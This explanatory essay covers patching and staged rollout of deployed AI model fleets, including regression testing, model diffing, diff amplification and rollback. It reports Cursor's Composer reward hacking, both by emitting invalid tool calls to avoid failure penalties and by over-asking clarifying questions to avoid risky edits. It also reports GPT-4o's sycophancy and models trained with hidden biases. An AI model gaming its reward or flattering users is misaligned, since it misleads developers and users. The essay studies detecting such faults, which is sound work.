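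The KL divergence between the old and new models, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in this small network and 71% in the language models. The size of the weight change and the number of changed weights did not consistently predict forgetting. A sparse patch therefore offers no particular protection against forgetting, even though reinforcement learning often produces both sparse patches and little forgetting.

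Supervised training can preserve a model's earlier abilities as well as reinforcement learning does if its examples are close to what the model would already write. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained a network on whichever correct labels required the smallest change in its outputs, it lost less of its earlier ability than it did with reinforcement learning.

Two later papers qualify these results. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that reinforcement learning preserved more of a model's internal structure but taught it the new task more slowly, and that KL divergence did not fully predict forgetting. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) argues that supervised training causes far less forgetting than earlier studies reported if the developer also considers older abilities when choosing the training settings.

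This matters for the equipment correction, which probably needs supervised training. The developer can still limit the damage by phrasing the examples in the model's usual style and checking older abilities before choosing a checkpoint.

### Patches that interfere with one another

Two patches that work separately can fail when combined. Suppose a developer merges two rank-1 adapters into the same base model they were trained on, and each adapter responds to one pattern in its input. If the first responds to (1, 0) and the second to (0.6, 0.8), an input of (1, 0) activates the first at full strength and the second at 60%. The second adapter then changes answers that only the first was meant to change. To avoid this interference, the two patterns would have to be at right angles, which ordinary training doesn't ensure.

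When two sparse patches are made separately from the same base version, applying the second after the first overwrites the first wherever both change the same weight. In the training runs that Zhu and colleagues compared, 55% to 60% of the weights that either run changed were changed by both. If two equally large patches overlapped that much, the second would overwrite about 71% to 75% of the first one's changes, leaving a fragment that nobody had trained on its own.

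The number of combinations also grows quickly. If customers can choose freely among ten optional patches, there are 1,024 possible models to test. A developer can avoid this by training each patch on top of the previous one and sending the patches in order, so that the fleet has only one current version.

Training in sequence avoids untested mixtures but can still erode earlier corrections. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on a series of tasks. By the end, its scores on earlier tasks were on average 13.93 points lower than just after it had learned them. Mixing some of the model's own answers to earlier tasks into the training data reduced the average drop to 2.29 points with a replay budget of 1%, and to 0.65 points with 10%. A developer who keeps the prompts from earlier patches can take this precaution with little extra training.

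Robots may need fewer precautions against forgetting. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) trained vision-language-action models on one task after another and found little forgetting when using reinforcement learning with LoRA. Replacing reinforcement learning with supervised training caused heavy forgetting.

### When a new template changes more

Full redeployment is not safer by default, because the risk comes from the training, and redeployment often involves far more training than a patch. The developer may have changed the training data, added several corrections at once or started from a different base model. Any of these can change answers that a narrow patch would not have affected, and when many things change together, the cause of a regression is harder to find.

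Training all the weights can also do more harm than training an adapter on the same data. Nghiem and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on subtly wrong professional advice. The model gave misaligned answers 12% to 18% of the time when they trained a rank-16 adapter and 28% to 34% of the time when they trained all the weights. Drake and Eberstadt found the reverse with insecure code, so a developer can't assume either method is safer without testing the actual model and correction.

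### The same fault in every copy

Once all the copies run the same version, they share its faults. Suppose a patch causes a dangerous answer in one request out of 100,000, perhaps because only an unusual phrase triggers it. A test with 1,000 typical requests has about a 1% chance of including the trigger. But if 10,000 copies each handle 100 requests a day, together they will give the dangerous answer about ten times a day.

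The failures may also happen at the same time. If a phrase in the news or a new kind of packaging triggers them, thousands of copies could encounter it on the same morning. An attacker who finds a prompt that works on one copy can expect it to work on the others.

Asking a second copy to check the first gives little protection. If two unrelated models each answer 1% of questions wrong and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 0.01% of questions. Two identical copies with the same error rate that always choose their most likely answer would both be wrong on 1%. Random variation in their wording might occasionally make them disagree, but they would usually still share the same errors. A checker with a different base model is more useful, although its errors may also overlap if it was trained on similar data.

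Both patches and templates create this problem, but a patch can create it faster. With the relays in the earlier example, a 108 MB patch reaches the whole fleet in seconds, so every copy could have a new fault before anyone reports it. However, identical copies make the fault easier to investigate, because the developer can reproduce it on one machine and test a single correction for all of them.

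## Testing what a patch does before the fleet receives it

A patch file contains only numbers, and reading them doesn't show how the patched model will behave. The developer has to apply the patch to its base version and test the complete model, as it would test a new template.

The test should use the same number format, tokenizer, instructions and tools as the copies. If some customers run the model with 8-bit weights, that version needs its own test, because the extra rounding changes the patched weights again. Cursor evaluated Composer 2 during training on a fixed version of its production servers and client software, so the model worked under the same conditions as it would with customers. After the test, a checksum can show whether each copy has the weights that passed.

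### Target tests and regression suites

A target test checks the behaviour that the patch should change. For the equipment correction, the developer would ask for the instruction in many wordings, and ask about similar equipment whose instructions are still valid. The questions must not appear in the training data, or the model may have memorised the answers. Arif and colleagues kept back a tenth of their toxicity prompts for testing and took further prompts from a separate collection. They also measured how fluent and varied the answers were, since a model could avoid toxic language by repeating one harmless phrase.

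A regression suite is a set of tasks that checks whether the model can still do what it did before. The developer runs the original and patched versions on the same tasks, which makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose a patch repairs 30 of 1,000 tasks and breaks 20. If repairs and regressions were equally likely, the gap between them would typically vary by about 7 tasks, so a gap of 10 could easily be chance. If each version ran a different set of 1,000 tasks with an accuracy of about 80%, the gap would typically vary by about 18 tasks. Using the same tasks also lets the developer rerun and examine the 20 that broke.

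Public test sets can be misleading because, as Cursor notes, their tasks often end up in training data. Cursor also notes that OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the coding test SWE-bench Verified after finding evidence that leading models could reproduce solutions from memory. Cursor's own suite, CursorBench, uses tasks from its engineers' real work. The median task changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two public sets, and the task descriptions are much shorter and vaguer. Cursor regularly replaces the tasks as its customers' work changes. A developer who does this also has to run the old version of the model on the new tasks to keep the scores comparable.

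### How much a clean test can rule out

Suppose the patched model completes n test tasks without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the tasks are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true failure rate were above this limit, fewer than one test in 20 would finish without a failure.

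If a patched model completes 3,000 test tasks without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%. A fleet of 10,000 copies that each handle 1,000 tasks a day completes 10 million tasks daily, so that rate would mean 10,000 failures a day.

| Test tasks without a failure | 95% upper limit | Failures a day at that limit, with 10 million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
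| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 10 |

These are upper limits, and the true number of failures may be zero. One failure during the test raises the limit to about 4.7 ÷ n.

The rule also relies on assumptions that are easy to violate. If the 3,000 tasks are rewordings of 30 questions, they may provide little more information than 30 independent trials, which would put the limit near 10%. The tasks must also resemble the fleet's real work, because a model that misbehaves only when someone mentions a fishing trip will pass any number of tests that never mention one. Finally, the scoring must recognise failures, which is difficult for faults such as flattery.

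### Comparing the two versions directly

Regression suites find only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to test for. *Model diffing* looks for any difference between two versions of a model. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) likens this to programmers reviewing an update by reading the 50 lines that changed instead of a million lines of code.

The simplest test compares only the answers of the old and new versions. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, sent 1,000 real user prompts to both versions of a model. They had another model describe how each pair of answers differed and summarise the recurring differences, which they then checked on 500 new prompts. Comparing two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite this way revealed undocumented changes in style. The share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%,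 and the share with equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. A test that scored only correctness would probably have missed both changes.

The method failed on a model trained to assume that its user was a woman. The method detected real side effects of the training, shorter and less detailed answers, but missed the assumption itself because the model never stated it in its answers to these prompts.

#### Looking inside the model

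Comparing the models' internal signals can reveal changes that hardly show in their answers. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this with 33 models that had each received narrow extra training:

1. They ran the old and new versions on 10,000 texts unrelated to the training.
2. They averaged the difference between the two versions' internal signals at each of the first five tokens.
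3. They translated these differences into words. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary".
4. They added the differences to the new model's signals as it wrote, which exaggerated what it had learned.

An AI agent then used the results to work out what the training was about. With five further questions to the models, it identified the general subject for 91% of them. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions. The method also worked on a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, where reading the training data would not have revealed the preference.

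A developer already knows what the training was meant to teach, so the 91% doesn't measure how often the method would find an unwanted side effect. The test models were also unusually easy to interpret. When Minder and colleagues mixed the training material with an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents' average grade fell to 2 out of 5 or lower. Broad chat training left few or no traces. Developers often mix in ordinary data to reduce forgetting, and this may also make a patch harder to inspect.

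*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) got better results with mixed data by comparing the scores, called logits, that a model gives to every possible next token. The method runs both versions of the model on ordinary text and counts which tokens' scores rise most often. This can reveal a change even if the favoured token still scores too low to appear in an answer. In models with deliberately hidden biases, a single pass with no hint of what to look for found words related to more than a third of the biases. It missed most of them, but the words it found are a useful start for an investigation.

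#### Making rare faults more frequent

A developer can also exaggerate the difference in scores while the model writes. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* calculates

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

where α sets the strength. Suppose a model is choosing between a safe word with a score of 10 in both versions and a harmful word whose score has risen from 0 to 2. The old model chooses the harmful word about once in 22,000 attempts and the new one about once in 3,000. With α = 1, its score becomes 4 and it appears about once in 400 attempts.

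Goodfire tested this on a small Llama model trained on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When asked an unrelated question about a marriage, the model gave a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. Amplification raised the rate to once in 30. At the original rate, 3,000 trials would have a 74% chance of missing the fault, while 100 trials at the amplified rate would have a 97% chance of finding it.

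In another experiment, Goodfire examined a model after only 5% of its reinforcement learning. The model refused a harmful request in all 50,000 ordinary attempts but complied in one of 25 amplified attempts. The fully trained model complied in one of 100 ordinary attempts, so amplification had revealed the fault early. Amplification greatly overstates how often a fault occurs, so the developer still needs ordinary trials to estimate the real failure rate. Too large an α also makes the text incoherent.

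#### Too many differences

Finding differences between models is often easier than deciding which ones matter. Anthropic says one comparison can flag thousands of internal features, of which only a few may correspond to risky behaviour. It suggests its comparison tool might have detected the sycophancy in GPT-4o before release, but this is untested because the tool had been used only on open models, the largest with about 20 billion weights.

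A large internal difference may also have nothing to do with the fault. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, studied one model that gave misaligned answers and another that endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. They chose internal features either by how much the features differed from those of a well-behaved model or by their estimated effect on the bad answers. More of the features chosen by estimated effect could strengthen or weaken the faults. One feature, associated with provocative language, could produce both faults.

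*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) made some progress on separating out the relevant changes by isolating the internal directions responsible for newly trained behaviours in ten test models with 1 to 9 billion weights. But these behaviours were narrow and deliberately planted, so the changes from a large update with many aims are likely to be harder to separate.

### Proving that two networks differ only slightly

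A test checks particular inputs, while a formal proof can cover every input in a stated region. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, call two networks f₁ and f₂ ε-equivalent if, for every input x in the region,

‖f₁(x) − f₂(x)‖ < ε

In other words, their outputs always differ by less than the chosen amount ε.

Suppose each version is a single neuron that multiplies its input by a weight and replaces negative results with zero. A patch raises the weight from 0.50 to 0.58, and the input can be anything from −1 to 1. Bounding each version's output separately gives 0 to 0.50 for the old one and 0 to 0.58 for the new one, which shows only that they differ by at most 0.58. Bounding the difference directly gives a limit of 0.08, about seven times tighter, because the results differ by at most 0.08 before negative values become zero, and that last step can't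 widen the gap.

VeryDiff, a program by Teuber and colleagues, follows the difference through all the layers of a network in this way. If the bound is too loose, it splits the input region in half and tries again on each half. On small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, it proved equivalence in 150 cases, compared with 121 for the best general-purpose tool. On networks that recognise handwritten digits, it proved equivalence in 352 cases, compared with 175.

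These networks are tiny compared with the model in the running example, which has 7 billion weights. The standard aircraft networks have 300 neurons and about 13,000 weights. No known method is fast in every case, and following the difference helps less as the two sets of weights move further apart.

Tools for checking a single network can handle larger networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes benchmarks that include VGG-16, an image network with about 138 million weights. But the most common question in this field is whether small changes to one input can alter the network's answer, which is a much narrower question than how two versions compare on everything users might ask. Ladner and colleagues still call the verification of neural networks an open problem. The competition's new file format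 can describe properties that involve several networks, which should make it easier to compare versions.

A small ε also doesn't guarantee the same decision. If the scores for two options go from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, each changes by only 0.02, but the preferred option switches. Teuber and colleagues therefore also tested a weaker guarantee, that the new network makes the same choice whenever the old one was sufficiently confident.

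For a language model, the developer would also have to define where behaviour should stay the same, and no simple range of numbers describes "every question except those about this piece of equipment". Formal checks for large models have a different purpose. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026), for example, compares two programs that implement the same model, not two sets of weights. For now, proving equivalence is realistic for a small controller in a robot or vehicle, but not for the large model that interprets instructions.

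### Running the new version in parallel

Developers can also run the new version alongside the old one on real requests. Users receive only the old version's answers, while the developer records and compares both. Unlike a prepared test, this uses the fleet's actual mix of requests. If 1% of 10 million daily tasks also go to the new version, the developer gets 100,000 comparisons a day. If none of them shows a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.003%, or 300 failures a day across the fleet. It is impractical for people to read that many answers, so a program would have to pick out the most important differences for them to examine.

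The method works less well when one action affects the next. In a conversation, the user replies to the old version's answer, so the test doesn't show how the conversation would have continued after the new version's answer. Running a coding agent's command twice could duplicate its changes, so the new version needs an isolated copy of the files. On a robot, the new version can compute a movement, but the next camera image shows the result of the old version's movement. The test may therefore miss small errors that would build up over a whole task.

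A robot also needs enough memory and processing power to run both models. If it doesn't have them, it can record its camera images and the developer can run the new model on them later. Neither method shows how people react to the new version, so the developer still has to release it to some users or a canary group to find out.

### Cursor: a new version every five hours

Cursor has automated much of this checking. In each five-hour cycle, according to Jackson and colleagues, the team turns users' reactions to billions of tokens into rewards, trains a new version of Composer on them, and runs it through test suites, including CursorBench. If there are no significant regressions, the team releases the new version to customers.

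In a comparison between groups of users, the training improved Composer 1.5 on three measures:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edits that stayed in the user's code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users or the margins of error. Detecting an effect of this size takes a lot of data. For example, if 10% of requests originally led to a dissatisfied follow-up and the 3.13% is a relative reduction, each group would need about 140,000 requests for an 80% chance of detecting it. A small robot fleet would take much longer to collect that many than a popular product would.

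Training on live reactions also led to two cases of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns rewards without doing what its developer wanted. In the first, Composer sometimes produced invalid commands when calling tools, such as one for reading a file. The training system discarded those examples, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failing by producing invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. The team corrected this by counting invalid commands as failures. Jackson and colleagues explain the cause of the problem but not how the team first noticed it.

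In the second case, part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits, and Composer received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Asking is sensible when a request is unclear, but nothing in the reward limited how often Composer did it. The team was monitoring how often Composer edited code, noticed the rate falling, and changed the reward.

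The second case shows how a test can favour the wrong behaviour. Composer 2's test suites include one for "eager editing", which checks whether the model leaves code alone when a user only asks a question. A model that never edits anything could pass that test, so there also needs to be a test with clear requests for edits, which the model fails if it asks a question.

Frequent releases can also hide a gradual decline. A developer releasing one version every five hours could release 33 in a week. If each version scored 0.2 percentage points lower than the last on a suite of 1,000 tasks, it would get only about two fewer answers right, but the total loss over the week would be 6.6 points. Comparing each new version with a fixed older one, as well as with its predecessor, would reveal the decline.

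### GPT-4o: an update that passed its tests

OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made its model more sycophantic, went through more kinds of tests than many patches would. OpenAI describes automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, as well as safety tests, hands-on sessions with expert testers, and a trial with a small number of users. The results were mostly good.

The expert testers who felt that something was slightly off didn't specifically report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o and was researching related problems, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. The company had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of the testers' impressions. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

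The changes OpenAI had combined included better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy under control. The user trial also measured thumbs-up ratings. If users reward flattery, training on their ratings can increase it, and a trial that uses the same ratings can make the result look like an improvement. Release decisions should therefore also rely on measures that were not used in training.

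The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early use and user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the instructions sent with each request, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began a 24-hour rollback to the previous version.

OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle and hadn't announced it in advance, but afterwards it concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". It added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said that behaviour problems could now block a release, even if the evidence came from testers' impressions and the user trial looked good. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early.

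### Whether a patch needs less testing

The best argument for testing a patch less is that it may leave parts of the system unchanged. Suppose the developer fixes the equipment instruction by adding text only to requests that mention the equipment. Every other request goes to the same model with the same input, so the old test results still apply to it. The developer still needs to test whether the filter selects the right requests and how the model answers the selected requests. An adapter that the software loads for only one customer also leaves other customers' answers unchanged.

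Delaying a patch can also do harm, because the fleet keeps making the error in the meantime. If one request in 10,000 concerns the equipment, a fleet that handles 10 million requests a day could give the outdated instruction 1,000 times a day, or up to 7,000 times during another week of testing. This is a reason to release the patch quickly when the known fault is serious and the patch is unlikely to cause a worse one.

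A change to the weights can affect unrelated requests, because the changed weights usually take part in answering every request. Programmers can often trace which other parts of a program use 50 changed lines, but nobody can yet reliably trace the effects of changed weights in a neural network. Narrow training can cause emergent misalignment in unrelated conversations, and the changes in GPT-4o's update caused trouble together even though each had looked good alone. A developer who patches frequently also has more opportunities to introduce a fault than one who releases a template twice a year.

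A patch's small size doesn't reduce the number of trials needed to test it either. That number depends on the failure rate the developer can accept and the number of tasks the fleet performs. To keep the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.01%, the developer needs 30,000 trials without a failure, whether the update is 26 bytes or 14 GB. Evidence from the old version can reduce that number only if the developer has good reason to believe that the patch didn't change the relevant behaviour.

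A patch can still save some testing work. The developer can reuse the old version's recorded answers and skip checks that new weight values can't affect, such as how much memory the model needs. Model diffing can help people decide where to look most closely. But the developer should run the full automated regression suite on any patch that changes the weights. Cursor's five-hour cycle suggests that this needn't take long.

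For an urgent fault, the developer can release a quick repair before the lasting one, much as OpenAI did when it changed GPT-4o's instructions before restoring the old model. In the equipment example, the developer could release a filter and a short added instruction after a few hours of targeted tests, while the weight patch goes through the full test suite.

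## Releasing a patch in stages and taking it back

Tests before release miss some faults, so a careful developer doesn't send a patch to the whole fleet at once. In a staged release, a small part of the fleet, the *canary group*, receives the patch first. The name comes from the canaries that miners took underground to detect poisonous gas.

For the equipment correction, a staged release could go as follows:

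1. The developer sends the patch to 100 of the 10,000 copies, chosen so that they cover the fleet's hardware, number formats and languages.
2. It waits for a fixed time, such as a day.
3. Meanwhile it compares the patched copies with copies that still run the old version, using signals such as crashes, complaints, refusals, and how often people take over from a robot.
4. It halts the release if the signals meet a stopping rule that it wrote beforehand.
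5. Otherwise it sends the patch to 1,250 copies, waits again, and then sends it to the rest.

Comparing the two versions over the same period matters because complaints may rise on a Monday morning regardless of which version is running. The stopping rule also has to cover unclear evidence. OpenAI has such a rule for monitoring its most capable models, mainly in training and evaluation. Staff are expected to pause the affected activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A developer could apply the same default to a release, pausing the rollout while staff disagree about what an alert means.

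### How long to watch the canary group

Suppose a fault has a probability r of appearing in one copy during one hour. If the hours are independent, the chance of seeing the fault at least once in m copies over t hours is

1 − (1 − r)^(mt)

A fault with r = 1/10,000 occurs on average once every 10,000 copy-hours. Running 100 copies for a day gives 2,400 copy-hours and a 21% chance of seeing the fault. If it did not appear in that trial and the patch went to a full fleet of about 10,000 copies, it would then appear about once an hour. A 95% chance of seeing it in the trial requires about 30,000 copy-hours, or 1,250 copies running for a day.

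| Copies with the patch | After 1 hour | After 1 day | After 1 week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 21% | 81% |
| 1,250 | 12% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

This waiting usually takes much longer than the transfer. With two one-day waits and 20 Mbit/s links, the staged release above takes just over two days with a 108 MB patch. Sending the full template instead at all three stages would add less than five hours. The main exceptions are machines that are rarely online and could need days to download a template. A developer who releases a new version every five hours, as Cursor sometimes does, would need about 6,000 copies in the canary group to reach the same 95% in that time.

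The formula also assumes that someone notices the fault whenever it appears. If users report only one case in ten, the developer needs ten times as many copy-hours, so the 1,250 copies have to run for ten days. Users may never report a fault they enjoy, such as flattery.

A change is harder to detect in a signal that has a normal background level. If the old version causes one complaint per 1,000 copy-hours, 100 copies will produce about 2.4 in a day. A patch that doubles the rate would produce about 4.8, but chance alone produces five or more on roughly one day in ten. With 1,250 copies, the daily counts would be about 30 and 60, which is a clear difference.

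Testing a patch on more copies can't always replace testing it for longer. A thousand copies watched for one day in the middle of the month won't receive the requests that accountants send at the end of it, and a delivery robot tested in June won't encounter snow.

### CrowdStrike: a configuration file that skipped the stages

The best-known example of an update that should have gone out in stages comes from ordinary software, CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor, a security program that watches computers for signs of attack. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) explains that new releases of the program went first to the company's own staff, then to early adopters, and then to everyone. Customers could also choose to stay one or two releases behind. But the configuration files that CrowdStrike sent out between releases to describe new patterns of attack did not go through the same stages.

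CrowdStrike released a faulty configuration file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024. The file crashed more than 8 million Windows computers, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a five-month-old mismatch. The definition of this type of file had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values. Tests and earlier files accepted any value in the last field, so the program never tried to read the missing value. The July file required a specific value in that field, which made the program read past the end of its list. This crashed Windows because part of the program runs in the core of the operating system. The software that checked the file before release had approved it because it also expected 21 values.

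CrowdStrike had released four earlier files of this type without trouble and relied partly on that record when it released the fifth. A canary group would almost certainly have caught the fault. Machines crashed the next time Windows reported a certain kind of communication between programs, so a few dozen would probably have revealed the fault within minutes.

Withdrawing the file protected computers that had been switched off, but it didn't repair those that had already crashed. Some could download the corrected file after a restart. Others crashed again first, and someone had to delete the file by hand, in some cases with a USB drive or a recovery key for the encrypted disk. It took until 29 July for about 99% of the sensors to be back online, and the number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week.

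The company now sends each new file to a canary group and then to larger and larger groups, pausing after each step to collect data. It tests every new file, and customers have more control over when and where the files arrive.

The case for staging applies directly to model patches. CrowdStrike stresses that the file was configuration data, not code. A file of new weights is also data that an existing program reads, and it can change what that program does as thoroughly as new code can. A developer who stages new templates but sends patches to everyone at once would repeat CrowdStrike's mistake. The developer should also test the exact patch in the exact software the copies use, because two components can each work as designed but be built for different formats of the file passed between them.

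A behavioural fault in a model is harder to detect quickly than CrowdStrike's crash, which was obvious and came almost at once, because the faulty model usually keeps running and gives fluent answers. An hour with a small canary group would have caught the fault in CrowdStrike's file but would probably miss one that appears once in 10,000 copy-hours. CrowdStrike could also add a check that prevents the program from reading past the end of the list, but no comparable check can rule out bad behaviour in a large model. A model is easier to repair in one way, because a copy that behaves badly can usually still receive a correction over the network.

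### Four ways back

The quickest way to return a copy to its old behaviour depends on what the patch changed and what the copy has kept. The times below are for the 7-billion-weight model on a 20 Mbit/s link. The times for applying a patch are based on Miahi and Belilovsky's measurements, and a robot's processor may be slower.

| Method | Extra storage on the copy | Time to return |
|---|---|---|
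| Remove an adapter that is still separate | None | Almost none |
| Apply a reverse patch kept on the copy | About 108 MB | About 2 seconds |
| Download and apply a reverse patch | None in advance | About 45 seconds |
| Switch to a second version in memory | 14 GB of memory | Almost none |
| Load a second version from disk | 14 GB of disk space | 7 seconds at 2 GB/s |
| Download the old template | None in advance | 93 minutes, plus loading |

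**Removing an adapter** works only if the copy hasn't merged it into the weights.

**A reverse patch** lists the same positions as the original patch, with the old values. A copy can make one by saving each value before overwriting it. An XOR patch can serve as its own reverse. To go back ten versions, the copy must apply ten reverse patches, newest first, or download one patch the developer has made between the two versions. Reverse patching fails if the weights are damaged. It is also slower after a long training run, when a 4.5 GB reverse patch would take 30 minutes to download.

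Restoring a second stored version doesn't depend on the current weights or a connection, so it suits robots and vehicles well. Few machines have enough memory to keep both versions loaded, but storing the second on disk takes only 14 GB and avoids a 93-minute download.

**Reloading the template** is the slowest method on a poor connection, but it works even if the copy's version record is missing or its weights are corrupt.

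A developer using any of these methods also has to restore the matching instructions, adapters and tokenizer, and should rehearse the rollback before the release. CrowdStrike added rollback tests to its plans after the July failure.

Stopping a copy can be faster than repairing it. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The control is part of the system that runs the models, so each job doesn't need its own off switch. A developer could stop the affected copies in a similar way and then take its time over the rollback, as long as users can manage without them for a while. A moving robot needs a safer response than switching off its model.

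### What a rollback doesn't undo

A rollback restores the earlier weights, but it doesn't undo the effects of the faulty version, such as an email it sent, a coding model's bad edits to a customer's files, a machine that someone damaged by following its instructions, or a decision based on its advice. The developer therefore needs a record of which version produced each answer or action, so that it can find and warn the people affected.

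The faulty version's text can also affect models that never had the patch. If a product saves conversations, the restored model may receive the bad answers as input and imitate them. If the developer trains later versions on those conversations, or on users' reactions to them, the fault can return. Removing only the visibly bad answers may not be enough, because the experiments on subliminal learning found that traits can pass through unrelated text. Excluding everything the faulty version wrote is safer, but this again requires a version number on every record.

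### Copies that are out of reach or too damaged to patch

A machine that goes offline with the faulty version keeps running it even after the developer withdraws the patch. A machine that has downloaded the patch and is set to install it when idle may do so even after the withdrawal. Each copy should therefore check that a version is still approved just before installing it, and check again when it reconnects.

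The developer has to decide in advance what a copy may do if it stays offline. One option is to have its permission to run expire after, say, a week without contact, when the machine returns to its older stored version or stops the functions that could cause harm. This limits how long a fault can last, but it also disables machines whose only problem is a bad connection. The choice should depend on what the machine does, since a robot in a remote clinic may be more dangerous switched off than slightly out of date.

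A machine can recover from some failures without a network connection. It keeps the old version on disk and starts the new one on trial. If the new version crashes repeatedly or doesn't pass a short test within a few minutes, a separate program loads the old one. This would catch a broken file, but a model that gives dangerous advice can still start normally and pass the test.

A model copy with damaged weights has to be restored from an intact set. If the damage also affects the software that downloads updates, the copy can't retrieve that set and someone has to visit the machine, as happened to CrowdStrike customers in 2024. The updating software should therefore be separate from the model and keep working when the model fails, and the developer shouldn't replace both in the same release.

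### The cost of running two versions

During a staged release, the fleet contains at least two versions. Two customers may get different answers to the same question, and support staff need to know which version each one has. In a hosted product, one conversation could move between servers and get answers from both versions, unless the developer keeps each user on one version throughout the release. Robots that work together can have a more serious problem if the new version hands over objects or divides tasks differently from the old one.

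Overlapping releases increase the number of versions in use. A developer who starts releasing a new patch every day, and takes two weeks to finish each release, will have about 14 versions in use at once. Patches then have to work with more base versions, and it is harder to tell which patch caused a change in complaints. Releasing patches less often or combining several into one avoids this, though a fault in a combined patch is harder to trace.

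These drawbacks are a reason not to prolong a release unnecessarily. But while the fleet is mixed, the copies on the old version serve as a comparison group and don't have any fault the patch introduces.

### When an urgent fix can skip stages

Waiting also prolongs any harm the old version is doing. In the earlier example, a fleet that handles 10 million requests a day gives the outdated equipment instruction 1,000 times a day. A two-day staged release would allow almost 1,900 more of these errors, since only a few copies have the correction before the final stage.

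Suppose the patch has a 2% chance of containing a hidden fault that spoils one answer in 100, or 100,000 a day across the fleet. If the developer releases the patch to everyone at once and needs a day to notice the fault and withdraw the patch, the expected number of bad answers is 2% × 100,000 = 2,000, which is about the same as the expected harm from waiting. If the developer needs only an hour, the expected number falls to about 83, and immediate release looks much better.

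This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, which they rarely are. If the outdated instruction could injure someone and the patch is likely to cause only clumsy wording, the case for releasing it quickly is stronger. The 2% is also a guess. But the calculation shows why a fast, tested rollback lets a developer release urgent patches sooner.

Even an urgent patch should go to a small group first. Testing it on 100 copies for ten minutes gives a 95% chance of catching a fault that strikes each copy every five or six hours on average, and a better chance of catching more frequent faults, such as a crash like CrowdStrike's. CrowdStrike sent its configuration files quickly because they helped customers detect new attacks, but a ten-minute delay would hardly have weakened that protection.

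### Rules for changing a product already in use

For some products, the developer can't decide alone when to release a patch. US law generally requires medical device manufacturers to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For devices that contain AI, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes how manufacturers can get approval for a series of updates in advance.

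The manufacturer submits a plan with the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will make and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application. The December 2024 version of the guidance gives retraining on new data of the same kind as an example of a suitable change. A change to the device's intended use doesn't qualify.

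Several of the recommendations match the precautions described above. The manufacturer should compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version. If a change fails its tests and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it should record this and not release the change. The plan should state whether updates will go to all devices or only to some, such as those in one hospital. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) adds that the update procedures should include monitoring, with triggers and rollback plans.

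The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers don't have to use a plan. But a manufacturer who departs from an authorised plan can break the law, because the device then generally counts as adulterated and misbranded.

In countries that apply UN Regulation 156, a manufacturer must pass an audit of how it manages software updates before it can get approval for a type of vehicle. The regulation entered into force in January 2021. *UNECE R156*, a guide from the software company itemis, gives July 2022 and July 2024 as the dates from which the regulation applied to vehicles.

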